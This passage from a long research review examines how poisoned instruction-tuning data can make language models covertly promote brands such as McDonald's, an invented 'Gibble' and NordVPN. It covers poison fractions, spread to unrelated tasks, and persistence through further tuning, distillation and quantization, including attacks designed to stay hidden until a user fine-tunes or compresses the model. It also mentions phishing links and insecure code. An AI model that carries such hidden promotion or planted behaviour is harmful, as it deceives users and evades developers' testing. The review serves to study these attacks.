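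Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for a trigger that switches the model's output from English to German. When they packed many poisoned examples into a single batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that success depends on how many successive training updates include some poison. Developers normally shuffle their training data, which would spread an attacker's examples thinly and unintentionally help the attack.

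In their fine-tuning experiments, a hundredfold increase in clean data barely weakened the attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The result also held for GPT-3.5-turbo, which they tuned through OpenAI's public service, so the finding is not limited to pre-training. But the attack depended on a trigger in every case, and the formula for f(r | q) suggests why that could be decisive. The effect on a given prompt depends on the share of poisoned answers among the training examples that resemble it. If only poisoned examples contain the trigger, that share is 100% for any prompt with the trigger, no matter how much other data the developer adds.

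In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues matched each poisoned example, a harmful question with the trigger and a compliant answer, with a harmful question without the trigger and a refusal. These refusals were the clean examples most likely to interfere with the poison. The clean data that grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples consisted of harmless questions, which have little bearing on whether the model should refuse harmful ones.

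In the McDonald's attack, by contrast, the share of poisoned answers among similar examples equals the poison fraction, so adding clean data lowers it. On this reasoning, an attacker who wants the model to name the brand in all kinds of responses has to increase the number of poisoned examples in proportion to the size of the dataset.

An attacker who targets only one subject has few or no clean examples to compete with. Yan and colleagues poisoned Alpaca with 520 examples about OpenAI, and a general-purpose dataset is unlikely to contain many others on that subject. The 25 review summaries that advertised Gibble had no clean summaries to compete with.

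This argument assumes that the model fits its training data closely, and real models may behave differently after three passes through the data. A direct test would hold the number of poisoned examples at 520, vary the number of clean ones from 5,000 to 500,000, and count how often each model names the brand when answering ordinary questions.

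## How far does the promotion spread to questions unlike the poisoned ones?

An attacker can write adverts for only a few kinds of question, but a chatbot's users ask thousands of kinds. Whether the model also advertises in its other answers depends largely on what the poisoned questions have in common. When Chaudhari and colleagues planted adverts across many kinds of task, the model sometimes advertised in tasks that were not in its training data, but they found no adverts in other kinds of task after poisoning only one.

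### Why a general habit is easy to learn

Instruction tuning minimises the cross-entropy loss on the reply, which adds −log f for each token, where f is the probability that the model gives that token. In a poisoned answer, one of those tokens is the brand name. If the model gives it a probability of 1 in 100,000, it adds 11.5 to the loss, while a token with a probability of 1 in 2 adds only 0.7. Training therefore strongly favours making the brand more probable. But the loss on the poisoned examples falls whether the model raises the brand's probability after every instruction or only after instructions like the poisoned ones.

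A toy calculation shows which change comes more easily. Suppose the model decides once per answer whether to advertise, and does so with probability

s = σ(a + wₖ)

where k is the kind of task, a is a general tendency to advertise, wₖ is an extra tendency that applies only to task k, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Let y be 1 for a poisoned answer and 0 for a clean one. The loss on one example is − y log s − (1 − y) log(1 − s), and its slope with respect to either a or wₖ is s − y. A poisoned example thus pushes both numbers up by 1 − s, and a clean example pushes both down by s. Every example in the dataset pushes on a, but only examples of task k push on wₖ.

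If the attacker spreads 50 poisoned pairs evenly over ten tasks, all 50 raise a, but only five raise each wₖ. At first, a rises ten times as fast as any wₖ, so the quickest thing for the model to learn is to advertise everywhere. If the attacker instead puts 25 poisoned pairs into one task, they raise a and that task's wₖ equally. The clean examples from other tasks then lower a without changing that wₖ, so the model ends up advertising only in that task.

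Clean examples also restrain the general habit in the first case. Each one has little effect at the start, when s is close to zero, but there are far more of them. With about 10,000 clean examples and 50 poisoned ones, their effects balance once the model advertises in about 0.5% of its answers. If training could change only a, the model would never advertise more often than the poison fraction. To advertise more often, it has to distinguish the poisoned kinds of task from the clean ones.

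### Evidence from inside tuned models

A real network has no single number a, but researchers have found something similar in models tuned on narrow tasks. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks such as always choosing the risky option. They used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. They compared what the add-on contributed to the model's internal activations at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the contributions lay along the same line across both texts.

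The add-on therefore behaved much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the activations. Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors from scratch, and in every task without a backdoor, these generalised at least as well as LoRA to questions unlike the training data. They propose that the original model already represents the general concept, such as risk, and uses it in many kinds of task. Pushing the activations towards that concept lowers the training loss and also changes the model's behaviour on other tasks.

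However, they also found that adding a vector to every prompt at the same position made the model take risks only when a trigger was present. Behaviour that appears in only one situation can therefore come from a change present in all of them.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested why a model would learn such a constant. They compared the activations of 33 narrowly tuned models with those of the originals on the first few tokens of random web text. The differences revealed the subject of the tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it. When they amplified the difference in a model tuned on risky financial advice, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by recommending high-growth stocks.

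Their explanation is that every tuning example shared some content, so the model could lower its loss by representing that content all the time. To check this, they replaced that component of the activations with its value from the original model. The loss on the tuning data rose in all three models they tried, and the loss on unrelated text fell in two of them, which is mostly what one would expect from overfitting.

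Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the effect. Minder and colleagues added 4,000 unrelated documents to 40,000 tuning documents, which reduced the traces substantially. With 80,000 unrelated documents, or two for each tuning document, steering had almost no more effect than in an ordinary model. An attacker who poisons 0.5% of a dataset has 199 clean examples for each poisoned one. The experiments used material such as false facts about cake baking, so they are only indirect evidence about adverts, but they suggest that a habit of promoting a brand, learned from a few poisoned pairs, should spread weakly.

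How the attacker writes the training prompts also affects how far the promotion spreads. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes training a model on answers that show an unwanted trait while adding a request for that trait to the prompts. The request reduces the pressure on the model to show the trait in general, and the model may learn to show it only when something in the context calls for it. AutoPoison does the reverse by deleting the request to advertise, which makes the model more likely to learn a general tendency to promote.

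Much of this work grew out of *emergent misalignment*, in which a model tuned on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, starts behaving badly on unrelated questions. The bad behaviour spreads unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict which questions a tuned model would answer badly from the activations those questions produced before tuning. They also found that tuning shifted activations in similar ways on training and test prompts. If adverts spread the same way, they should appear first on questions that the model already represents similarly to the poisoned ones. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason narrow data generalises so broadly as contested.

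### Adverts in many kinds of task

Chaudhari and colleagues measured the spread of adverts directly. They further tuned Gemma2-9B, an open Google model that was already instruction-tuned, on 10,000 examples for ten epochs, or passes through the data. They call this model the teacher because they later trained a smaller student model on its answers. For broad promotion, they planted 50 adverts for the invented company Gibble, or 0.5% of the training set. They repeated the experiment three times and scored 500 test answers, discarding any answers to users who had asked about Gibble.

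The teacher advertised in 69.2% of its answers to new questions of the poisoned kinds. It advertised in 5.6% of its answers, or about 28 out of 500, on 50 randomly chosen tasks that had not appeared in training. A teacher tuned without the poison never advertised.

Some of the adverts had little to do with the question. When asked to find two numbers in a list that add up to 53, the poisoned teacher correctly gave 20 and 33, then recommended Gibble Sheets, a spreadsheet program, for working on projects with a team. When asked for the connecting word between two sentences about Palestinian refugees, it answered "Thus" and suggested Gibble Search for learning more about the history. The model had learned to choose a product that loosely suited the subject rather than repeat a slogan.

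The gap between 69.2% and 5.6% fits the toy calculation. The researchers drew the adverts from ten kinds of task and the clean examples from 20 others, so adverts appeared in about a third of the kinds of task but in only one of every 200 examples. The model's rate of advertising on unseen tasks, 5.6%, fell between these two proportions. It had learned some general tendency to advertise, but most of what it had learned was specific to the kinds of task in which it had seen adverts.

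A second teacher, Alibaba's Qwen2-14B, showed a similar pattern, advertising in 63.2% of answers on the poisoned kinds of task and 1.6% on unseen ones. The gap also appeared without LoRA, when Chaudhari and colleagues tuned all of Gemma2-9B's weights on answers with a phishing link. That model gave the link in 63.6% of answers on the poisoned kinds of task and 5.6% on unseen ones.

Counting adverts may understate how much the model has changed. The researchers also examined which tokens were most probable as a poisoned model wrote its answers. The token for "Gibble" was very often among the top 64, whereas in a clean model it was never a likely candidate. The brand may therefore be close to appearing at many points where the model writes another word. But a high rank is weaker evidence than a high probability, because the fortieth most likely token may have a chance of one in many thousands,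 in which case the model would almost never write it.

### Adverts in one kind of task

To confine the promotion to one task, Chaudhari and colleagues planted only 25 adverts, or 0.25% of the training set, all in summaries of product reviews. The Gemma teacher then advertised in 69.4% of its review summaries, and the Qwen teacher in 93.2%. Neither advertised in its answers on other tasks. The Gemma figure is not very stable, since its standard deviation across the three runs was 9.8 percentage points and another experiment with the same kind of teacher gave 55.6%.

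Since the other tasks were chosen at random, most probably had little in common with product reviews. The researchers therefore also tried five tasks that involved summarising other things, such as articles and film reviews, and five that involved products, such as judging whether a review was positive. The teacher never advertised in these tasks either. It probably would have if it had learned to advertise whenever someone asks for a summary or mentions a product.

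The promotion stayed within review summaries because all the poisoned adverts came from that one task, not because there were fewer of them than in the broad attack. When Chaudhari and colleagues raised the number to 75 (0.75%), the promotion rate exceeded 80% on review summaries and stayed at zero on other tasks. In the broad attack, 75 adverts brought the highest rate on the poisoned kinds of task to about 80%.

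The model may have tied the adverts to the wording of the instruction rather than to the task itself. The dataset gives each task a standard instruction, and the printed examples of review summaries all begin with nearly the same sentence, "In this task, you're given reviews of a product". That sentence could have worked much like a trigger phrase, which would explain why summaries of film reviews contained no adverts. If so, a customer who pasted in a review and asked "is this any good?" might not see an advert either. Testing the model with reworded instructions would show whether the adverts depend on that sentence.

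Zero adverts in 500 answers doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. A model that advertised in 0.6% of its answers would still have about a 5% chance of producing none in 500. But a developer who tested a model on several hundred varied questions would probably find nothing wrong. A standard benchmark wouldn't reveal the poisoning either, since the poisoned teachers answered multiple-choice questions about as accurately as clean ones.

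The model can also learn to promote an idea that has no fixed name. In other experiments, Chaudhari and colleagues poisoned requests for children's poems so that the poems would be set in the United States, and summaries of recipe reviews so that they would suggest a meat dish. The poisoned teacher set 76.0% of its poems in the United States, compared with 0.2% for a clean teacher, and suggested meat in 46.8% of its summaries, compared with none. A trade association could use this kind of poison to promote beef without naming a company. Similar poison in programming examples led the teacher to generate passwords insecurely in 75.8% of cases and import an unverified software library in 58.0%.

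### How large was the dose?

A poison fraction of 0.25% sounds tiny, but it describes the whole dataset, and the model learned to advertise in only one task. What matters for that task is how many of its own examples were poisoned. If p is the overall poison fraction, cₖ the share of the poison that falls in task k, and αₖ the share of the clean data in that task, the local fraction is

dₖ = p·cₖ / (p·cₖ + (1 − p)·αₖ)

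In the McDonald's experiment, cₖ and αₖ were about equal, so the local fraction was p. Chaudhari and colleagues drew the poison from tasks outside the 20 that made up the clean data. Taken literally, this description means αₖ was zero and dₖ was 100% for every poisoned task.

This is an interpretation of the set-up; Chaudhari and colleagues present the low overall fraction as a sign of how little poison the attack needs. The teacher had also seen some clean examples that could counteract the poisoned ones. It had already gone through instruction tuning, which presumably included many ordinary summaries, and some of the 20 clean tasks may have resembled the poisoned ones. This may be why it left the advert out of about 30% of its summaries, even though every recent example had contained one.

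Clean examples of the same task would have greatly reduced the adverts' share of its training data. The 20 clean tasks had 500 examples each. If product-review summaries had been one of them, the 25 adverts would have made up about 4.8% of that task's examples. A model that fitted those data closely would advertise in about one summary in 20 if it sampled its tokens at random, and perhaps almost never if it always took the most probable one. The experiment therefore shows what an attacker can do in a task that the rest of the data doesn't cover, but it is much weaker evidence about a task for which the developer already has plenty of clean examples.

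Chaudhari and colleagues compared four ways of choosing tokens, and the teacher's rate on review summaries stayed between 56.6% and 58.6%. This seems to conflict with the McDonald's experiment, where always taking the most probable token may have suppressed the adverts. The same reading explains the difference. When nearly every relevant example contains an advert, the advert is often the most probable continuation, so the method of choosing tokens has little effect. It should matter more when adverts are a small minority of the answers to similar questions.

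An attacker who knows a dataset's gaps could exploit them. If the dataset had no examples about a product category or a kind of request, the attacker's 25 examples would be all of its training data on that subject, at least until someone else contributed some.

### From chemistry problems to VPN adverts

*Thought-Transfer*, which shares some authors with the Gibble experiments, describes promotion that seems to spread between much more distant subjects. The researchers tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for three epochs on 1,000 problems with written-out reasoning. They poisoned the reasoning in ten organic-chemistry examples (1%) so that it recommended NordVPN. They then asked the model 100 questions about online privacy, none of which had appeared in training. The tuned model recommended NordVPN in 69.0% of its final answers, while the original model never did.

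The poisoned questions were about chemistry, but the poisoned reasoning also discussed privacy, so the model saw ten passages that connected online privacy with NordVPN. Extending the promotion to questions about laptops and public Wi-Fi therefore required less generalization than the difference in topic suggests.

However, the model did have to carry the brand from the reasoning into the answer. None of the ten final answers in the training data mentioned NordVPN, yet the model recommended it in most of its own final answers about privacy. This means that an advert placed only in the training data's reasoning, which users never see, can spread to the answers they read.

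The researchers ran a similar test within one subject, promoting an invented textbook called *The Organic Chemist*. After training on ten poisoned chemistry examples, the model recommended the book in 79.0% of its answers to questions about chemistry learning materials. It never did so in 100 answers about other subjects, such as physics and mathematics. This suggests the model had learned to connect the book with chemistry rather than to advertise in general. In terms of the toy calculation, the poisoned examples shared the subject of their inserted passages.

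False ideas spread less easily than product names. A model trained on poisoned reasoning that overstated how anonymous a VPN makes its users repeated the error in 22.0% of its answers about privacy. A false claim about which molecules are aromatic, planted in chemistry examples, appeared in 43.0% of answers to chemistry questions. The researchers suggest that correct facts from pre-training compete with the false ones. Pre-training had given the model no comparable facts against an unfamiliar textbook.

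Across model versions with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the attack also worked better on the larger ones. Doubling the number of poisoned examples to 20 (2%) raised the success rate above 80%. Letting the model write longer reasoning made little difference to the adverts. In a separate programming test with 200 poisoned examples out of 20,000 (also 1%), the model imported the attacker's chosen software library in 98% of its web-scraping programs.

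The NordVPN test compares the poisoned model with the original model, not with one tuned on a clean version of the same 1,000 problems. A model tuned on the clean version might also mention NordVPN occasionally, since the product is well known and tuning on long reasoning could make answers more detailed. This probably explains little of the effect, because the effect is so large and clean data gave a rate of zero in the test that varied the number of poisoned examples. The sample of 100 questions also leaves a wide margin of error, from roughly 60% to 78%.

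The training data was designed to contain no questions about online privacy. If it also contained no clean discussion of the subject, the model learned about VPNs during tuning only from the ten poisoned passages, and the local fraction was again close to 100%.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The table brings together the triggerless attacks in which the attacker could only contribute data.

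| Study and target | Model | Poisoned examples | Epochs | Test questions | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, McDonald's | OPT, 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters | 520 to 5,200 (1% to 10%) | 3 | 15,011 on mixed tasks | Below 8% |
| Chaudhari and colleagues, Gibble in many tasks | Gemma2-9B | 50 (0.5%) | 10 | 500 | 69.2% on poisoned kinds of task, 5.6% on unseen tasks |
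| Chaudhari and colleagues, Gibble in many tasks | Qwen2-14B | 50 (0.5%) | 10 | 500 | 63.2% on poisoned kinds of task, 1.6% on unseen tasks |
| Chaudhari and colleagues, Gibble in one task | Gemma2-9B | 25 (0.25%) | 10 | 500 | 69.4% on that task, 0% on others |
| Chaudhari and colleagues, Gibble in one task | Qwen2-14B | 25 (0.25%) | 10 | 500 | 93.2% on that task, 0% on others |
| *Thought-Transfer*, NordVPN | Qwen2.5-14B | 10 (1%) | 3 | 100 on online privacy | 69.0% |
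| *Thought-Transfer*, invented textbook | Qwen2.5-14B | 10 (1%) | 3 | 100 on chemistry learning materials | 79.0% |

The rates in the table are shares of different things, so the roughly tenfold rise between 2023 and 2026, with far fewer poisoned examples, doesn't show that the attack became more effective. The McDonald's rate covers all sorts of instructions, while most of the high rates cover only the questions the attacker targeted. If 1% of the requests to a chatbot were for summaries of product reviews, a model that advertised in 69.4% of those summaries and nowhere else would advertise in about 0.7% of all its answers, which is well within the range of the McDonald's models.

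The experiments also differed in how many clean examples resembled the poisoned ones. In the McDonald's experiment, the training data included at least nine clean answers to the same general mix of instructions for every poisoned one. In the later experiments, few clean examples shared the poisoned examples' task or subject.

The models differ in size and age, and in how many times they saw the poison. Counting repeats, a model trained for ten epochs on 25 adverts sees 250 poisoned examples. The NordVPN model saw only 30, and the most heavily poisoned McDonald's models saw 15,600. Chaudhari and colleagues found that training for fewer epochs did not greatly reduce the rate, so repetition probably explains less of the difference than competition does. To separate these influences, someone would have to train the same model on both kinds of poison, with the same clean data, and score it on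 both the targeted questions and a general mix.

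## Do the brand mentions survive further tuning, distillation and compression?

Shu and colleagues counted McDonald's mentions right after the poisoned instruction tuning, but most models change again before anyone uses them. A company may tune a model on its own examples, adjust it to people's preferences, train a smaller model on its answers (distillation), or quantize it to save memory. The evidence is clearest for distillation, which made the adverts more frequent. Further tuning on clean data seems to make adverts rarer without reliably removing them, but there is less evidence for this, and most of it comes from attacks in which the attacker trained the whole model.

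### More tuning on clean examples

The toy calculation that explained how adverts spread also gives a rough idea of what clean tuning should do. There, the model's probability s of advertising depended on a general tendency a and a task-specific tendency wₖ, and every clean example lowered a in proportion to s. Call that amount ηs, where η is the size of a training step. If the model has only the general tendency and s is small, each clean example changes s by about −ηs². After n clean examples, starting from s₀,

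1/s ≈ 1/s₀ + ηn

A model that advertises in 1% of its answers would need 100/η clean examples to reach 0.5%, then another 200/η to reach 0.25%. The advertising declines more and more slowly because a model that rarely advertises already answers much like the clean examples and has little left to learn from them.

Advertising confined to one task should survive further tuning for longer. Clean examples from other tasks do not change wₖ, and they hardly change a, because the model already answers those tasks without adverts. A model that advertises only in review summaries might therefore keep doing so after long training on mathematics. Training on clean review summaries should make it advertise less.

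The closest measurement is a by-product of an experiment in *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to build models that advertise McDonald's only after a user has tuned them, but an early version of one model, Llama-3.2-1B, named McDonald's in 11.2% of its answers before any user tuning. They then tuned it on clean data for 2,000 steps, or 64,000 examples counting repeats. The rate fell to 3.9% after programming exercises and 5.0% after mathematics problems, but only to 10.4% after questions about medical research.

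The attackers trained this model to advertise after tuning, so its adverts may have lasted better than those of a model that had only learned from poisoned examples. A similar result for another behaviour supports this. One of their models refused 95.8% of harmless requests before clean tuning and 76.7% after tuning on mathematics problems, but only 16.5% after tuning on programming exercises. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that their training method makes the behaviour more persistent.

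A more direct test would start with a model poisoned only through its data. It could follow the design in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), which plants a trigger-based backdoor with poisoned film reviews, tunes the model on clean film reviews, then tunes it again on programming and mathematics. If the poisoned data contained adverts instead of the backdoor, the first round of further tuning would show how well clean examples of the same task remove the habit of advertising, and the second would show how unrelated tuning affects any of the habit that remains.

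### Adverts that appear only after tuning

Tuning on clean data can also make a model start advertising. In their main experiment, Gloaguen and colleagues assumed an attacker who trains a model and publishes it for others to download. During training, the attacker repeatedly simulates a user's tuning and adjusts the model so that it advertises only after that tuning. The adverts came from an updated version of the 2023 McDonald's dataset.

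The table gives the share of answers to about 1,500 general instructions that named McDonald's, before and after 2,000 steps of clean tuning.

| Model | Before tuning | After general instructions | After programming | After mathematics | After medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
| Phi-2 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |

Comparable unpoisoned models never exceeded 0.1%, so the adverts did not come from the users' data. A company that tuned a poisoned Phi-2 to solve mathematics problems and tested it only on mathematics could release a model that names McDonald's in most of its answers to other questions.

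Tuning on general instructions did not trigger the adverts. Gloaguen and colleagues explain that this data directly counteracts the attack because it trains the model to answer ordinary questions without mentioning McDonald's. But the attacker had also used general instructions to simulate the user's tuning, which may have contributed to the failure. When the researchers simulated tuning on one of the other datasets instead, the attack was always weakest against users who tuned on that dataset.

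In the researchers' own tests, the attack's success depended heavily on the user's tuning choices, although they call it robust to them. With their standard settings, tuning Llama-3.2-1B on medical questions gave an average mention rate of 43.6% over five runs. The rate fell to 8.8% when they trained only a LoRA add-on, to 4.8% at a fifth of the standard learning rate, and to 0.6% at twice the standard rate. With LoRA tuning on programming exercises, it was only 0.2%. Extending tuning from 2,000 to 10,000 steps also lowered the rate, from 43.6% to 31.1% with medical questions and from 26.1% to 8.2% with mathematics.

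An attack that only works some of the time may still be enough for the attacker. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that if thousands of people download and tune the model, it doesn't matter much that many of them never see an advert. The attacker can also give people a reason to choose the model. The researchers made a version of Llama-3.2-3B that scored 48% on a test of Galician, against 42% for the ordinary version. Their version named McDonald's in 1.4% of its answers before further tuning and in 92.3% after tuning on medical questions.

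Fine-tuning can bring out injected content even when the attack was not designed for that purpose. *All-in-One* (2026) describes such an attack on Llama-3.1-8B. When the model was tuned on Wikipedia text, content injection succeeded in 71% of cases after 100 steps and 69% after 400, and the rate was still high after 1,500. Tuning on programming exercises produced no injected content, although exercises from the same collection had brought out the McDonald's adverts in a different compromised model. Whether a dataset triggers injected content may therefore depend on which compromised model is tuned on it.

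A contractor who only supplies examples cannot arrange for adverts to stay hidden until a later stage. The early Llama version is more relevant to that contractor's case, and clean tuning reduced the adverts in that version.

### Preference tuning

Developers often follow supervised tuning with training on preference data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether a preference for a product survives both stages. They planted the preference in the pre-training text, an earlier stage than an instruction-tuning attacker would target.

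The researchers trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 100 million, were poisoned. For the product attack, they chose 50 pairs of competing products and randomly picked a favourite from each. The poisoned documents were conversations in which a user asks, for instance, whether HP or Epson printers are more reliable, and the assistant always chooses the favourite. The attack used no trigger. They wrote 50 questions for each pair and held out ten of them for testing.

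The models then went through ordinary supervised tuning for helpfulness and safety, followed by direct preference optimisation on the same datasets. For each test question, the researchers compared the probabilities that the finished model gave to an answer favouring the chosen product and to one favouring its rival. Compared with unpoisoned models, the poisoned models consistently gave relatively more probability to answers favouring the chosen products. The researchers also planted false claims in the same way, and after all the later tuning, a 7-billion-parameter model still produced the answer that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

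Standard safety tuning overwrote another of Zhang and colleagues' attacks, an attempt to teach the models to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared. They contrast this result with earlier work on "sleeper agents", in which a backdoor planted by fine-tuning outlasted safety training, and suggest that their own models may have been too weak to learn the behaviour well.

Another possible explanation, which would also account for the survival of the product preference, is that clean data can only correct a model on subjects the data covers. Safety tuning includes many examples of how to respond to harmful requests, so it directly trains the model not to comply with them. But a general collection of helpful conversations probably contains few, if any, comparisons of HP and Epson printers.

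The product result is good evidence that a bias can outlast both stages, but it is weaker evidence about adverts like the McDonald's mentions. The test questions named both products and asked the model to choose, so they did not measure whether it would bring up HP printers unprompted. Comparing probabilities also counts a slight preference as a success. Finally, the attacker used a very large amount of poisoned text, about a million tokens or more for each comparison if it was evenly divided. The 520 answers that made up 1% of the McDonald's dataset came to a tiny fraction of that.

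Preference tuning can also trigger hidden adverts. Gloaguen and colleagues applied direct preference optimisation to their compromised Llama-3.2-1B, using a public preference dataset, and the mention rate rose to an average of 12.0%. The runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points. The adverts appeared even though the attacker had simulated only supervised tuning.

### Distillation

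Developers use distillation to make a smaller model that is cheaper to run. They train this student model on a teacher model's answers with the same loss as in instruction tuning, so the student is trained to imitate any adverts in those answers along with the rest of the text.

Chaudhari and colleagues distilled the teacher models they had poisoned with adverts for Gibble. Each teacher answered 5,000 prompts, 500 from each of ten kinds of task, and the researchers trained Gemma2-2B on the answers for ten epochs. The attacker added nothing at this stage.

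When the attacker aimed for broad promotion, with 50 poisoned examples (0.5%), the student advertised in 73.6% of its answers on those ten kinds of task, compared with 69.2% for the teacher. On unseen tasks, the student advertised in 33.4% of its answers and the teacher in 5.6%. A student that learned from a clean teacher never advertised.

The student also inserted adverts where its teacher had not. In one review, a customer called a product's chocolate flavour gross and its garlic flavour fantastic. The teacher's summary of the review contained no advert, but the student's added that Gibble Search could help the reader discover new recipes.

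When the attacker had poisoned only review summaries, with 25 examples (0.25%), the student advertised in 76.9% of its review summaries and the teacher in 69.4%. Neither advertised in other tasks. This difference alone could be due to chance, because the rates varied by 7 to 10 percentage points between runs. But the student had the higher rate in every other pairing the researchers tried, including those in which the two models came from different companies.

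| Teacher and student | Unseen tasks, broad attack: teacher | Unseen tasks, broad attack: student | Target task, single-task attack: teacher | Target task, single-task attack: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B to Gemma2-2B | 5.6% | 33.4% | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2-14B to Qwen2-7B | 1.6% | 38.0% | 93.2% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2-14B to Gemma2-2B | 1.6% | 46.8% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| Gemma2-9B to Qwen2-7B | 4.4% | 44.8% | 55.6% | 74.6% |

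The paper's headline figure, a 29-fold increase on unseen tasks, comes from the third pairing. The ratio is so large partly because the teacher advertised in only eight of 500 answers; three more adverts would have lowered the ratio to about 21. The rates themselves are more informative. A developer who tested this teacher on unseen tasks would have found an advert in about one answer in 60, while the student advertised in nearly half.

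Other planted content was also more common in the student than in the teacher. When a teacher was poisoned with a phishing link, its student gave the link in 32.0% of answers on unseen tasks, compared with the teacher's 5.6%. The share of children's poems set in the United States rose from 76.0% in the teacher to 89.0% in the student, and the share of recipe summaries that suggested meat rose from 46.8% to 72.4%. In the poems and recipe summaries, the student cannot have been just copying a rare word.

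Clean instruction tuning before distillation seems to give a student model some protection, though not much. The students in the table had already been tuned this way. When Chaudhari and colleagues instead started from a version of Gemma2-2B that had only been pre-trained, its rate on unseen tasks was 50.6%, compared with 36.6% for the instruction-tuned version in the same experiment.

### Why a student might advertise more than its teacher

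The most likely reason for the jump on unseen tasks is that far more of the student's training data was poisoned than the teacher's, though Chaudhari and colleagues did not test this. The teacher advertised in roughly 69% of its answers on the ten poisoned kinds of task, and the researchers used the same ten for distillation. About 3,460 of the student's 5,000 training examples, or 69%, therefore contained adverts, compared with 0.5% of the teacher's.

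The student also never saw the 20 clean tasks that had limited the teacher's general tendency to advertise. Every kind of task it trained on included adverts, so a general rule to advertise fitted its data about as well as any narrower rule. Its earlier clean tuning may have kept the rate on unseen tasks at 33.4%, well below 69%.

The same reasoning fits the single-task attack, in which the teacher put adverts for Gibble into about 347 of the 500 review summaries and none of the 4,500 other answers. The student's training data thus clearly linked Gibble to review summaries alone, and the student never advertised in another task.

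If this explanation is right, the large increase depends on a set-up that favours the attacker. A developer who distilled a teacher on a wide range of tasks would collect mostly clean answers, since the teacher seldom advertises on tasks that weren't poisoned. The student should then advertise less on unseen tasks. Adding the teacher's answers on its 20 clean tasks to the student's training data and measuring the rate again would test this.

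The smaller increase on the target task needs a different explanation. The student may not learn to predict which reviews made its teacher leave out the advert. It would then learn that a review summary usually ends with an advert, and if it always picked the most probable continuation, a teacher's advertising rate of 69% would become a student's rate closer to 100%.

This can't be the full explanation. The teacher that suggested meat did so in fewer than half of its summaries, so a student that followed the majority should have suggested it less often, but the student's rate rose to 72.4%. The student also still advertised Gibble more often than its teacher when the models chose their tokens partly at random. With one common sampling method, the student advertised it in 64.6% of review summaries and the teacher in 56.6%.

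Some developers use logit distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's text and also from the probabilities the teacher assigned to the most likely tokens at each position (the top 128 in this experiment). One would expect this to pass on more of the promotion, because "Gibble" often ranked high among a poisoned model's likely tokens even where the model wrote something else.

Logit distillation had a small measured effect compared with training on text alone. It raised the student's rate from 70.4% to 72.2% on the poisoned types of task in the broad attack, and by 4.2 percentage points on review summaries in the single-task attack. On unseen tasks, it lowered the rate from 36.6% to 32.8%. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that logits probably transfer the bias more effectively, but each of these differences is smaller than the variation they found between runs of text distillation.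 It is safer to conclude that both methods pass on the adverts about equally well.

### Quantization

Quantization involves no new training examples, so nothing in the process teaches a model to stop advertising. Common methods divide the weights into blocks and scale each block by its largest absolute value, s. They then round every scaled weight to the nearest value α on a fixed list. The compressed model computes with

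ŵ = s · α

in place of the original weight w. An 8-bit format allows up to 256 values of α and a 4-bit format only 16, so 4-bit rounding disturbs the weights much more.

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* gives evidence that adverts can survive this rounding. The researchers tuned two small models, Phi-2 and Gemma-2B, with the 5,200 McDonald's answers from 2023. Under three quantization methods, Phi-2 named McDonald's in 35.7% to 45.3% of its answers and Gemma-2B in 65.9% to 74.7%. The attacker controlled the training, so the result does not measure how well the much weaker promotion that a contractor could cause would survive.

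The attacker could also hide the adverts at full precision by training the models further on clean answers. Both models then mentioned McDonald's in only 0.13% of their full-precision answers, or two in 1,500. Before the attack, the rate was 0.07% for one model and zero for the other, so a user who tested the published version would have noticed nothing. The quantized versions still mentioned McDonald's at the high rates. The attack also worked on Phi-3-mini, which had already gone through safety training, with mentions in 0.27% of answers at full precision and up to 72.3% after quantization.

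A developer who tunes a poisoned model on clean data need not expect quantization to bring the adverts back. In this attack, the attacker had designed the clean training to leave the quantized version unchanged. When the researchers instead used ordinary clean training in a related attack, which made a model write insecure code, the quantized version was no less secure than the full-precision one.

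Quantization can also trigger adverts that an attacker designed to appear after fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues' compromised Llama-3.2-1B, which was built this way, named McDonald's in 0.3% of its answers at 16 bits and 0.4% at 8 bits, but in 91.8% at 4 bits without any fine-tuning. The coarser rounding apparently changed the weights enough to have the same effect as a user's fine-tuning.

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* reports results only for small models, because computing costs ruled out tests on models with around 70 billion parameters. It also leaves out quantization methods that choose the rounding by optimising it on sample data. Those methods are harder to target, partly because one party usually quantizes the model and distributes the compressed version, so users test the same version that they run.

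## Who would profit from such an attack, and has anyone tried it?

Companies already try to get chatbots to recommend them. The documented attempts use an assistant's saved memory or text on the web, and none involves poisoned instruction-tuning data. Whether anyone would poison that data depends on how much a mention is worth and how easily an advertiser can get one by other means.

### Who would want a mention

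The most obvious beneficiary is a company that wants potential customers to hear its name. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* gives the example of an attacker who adds training examples that make the model promote the attacker's products when users ask questions. Because such a company would care who hears its name and in what tone, it would do best to poison only examples with questions about its own line of business.

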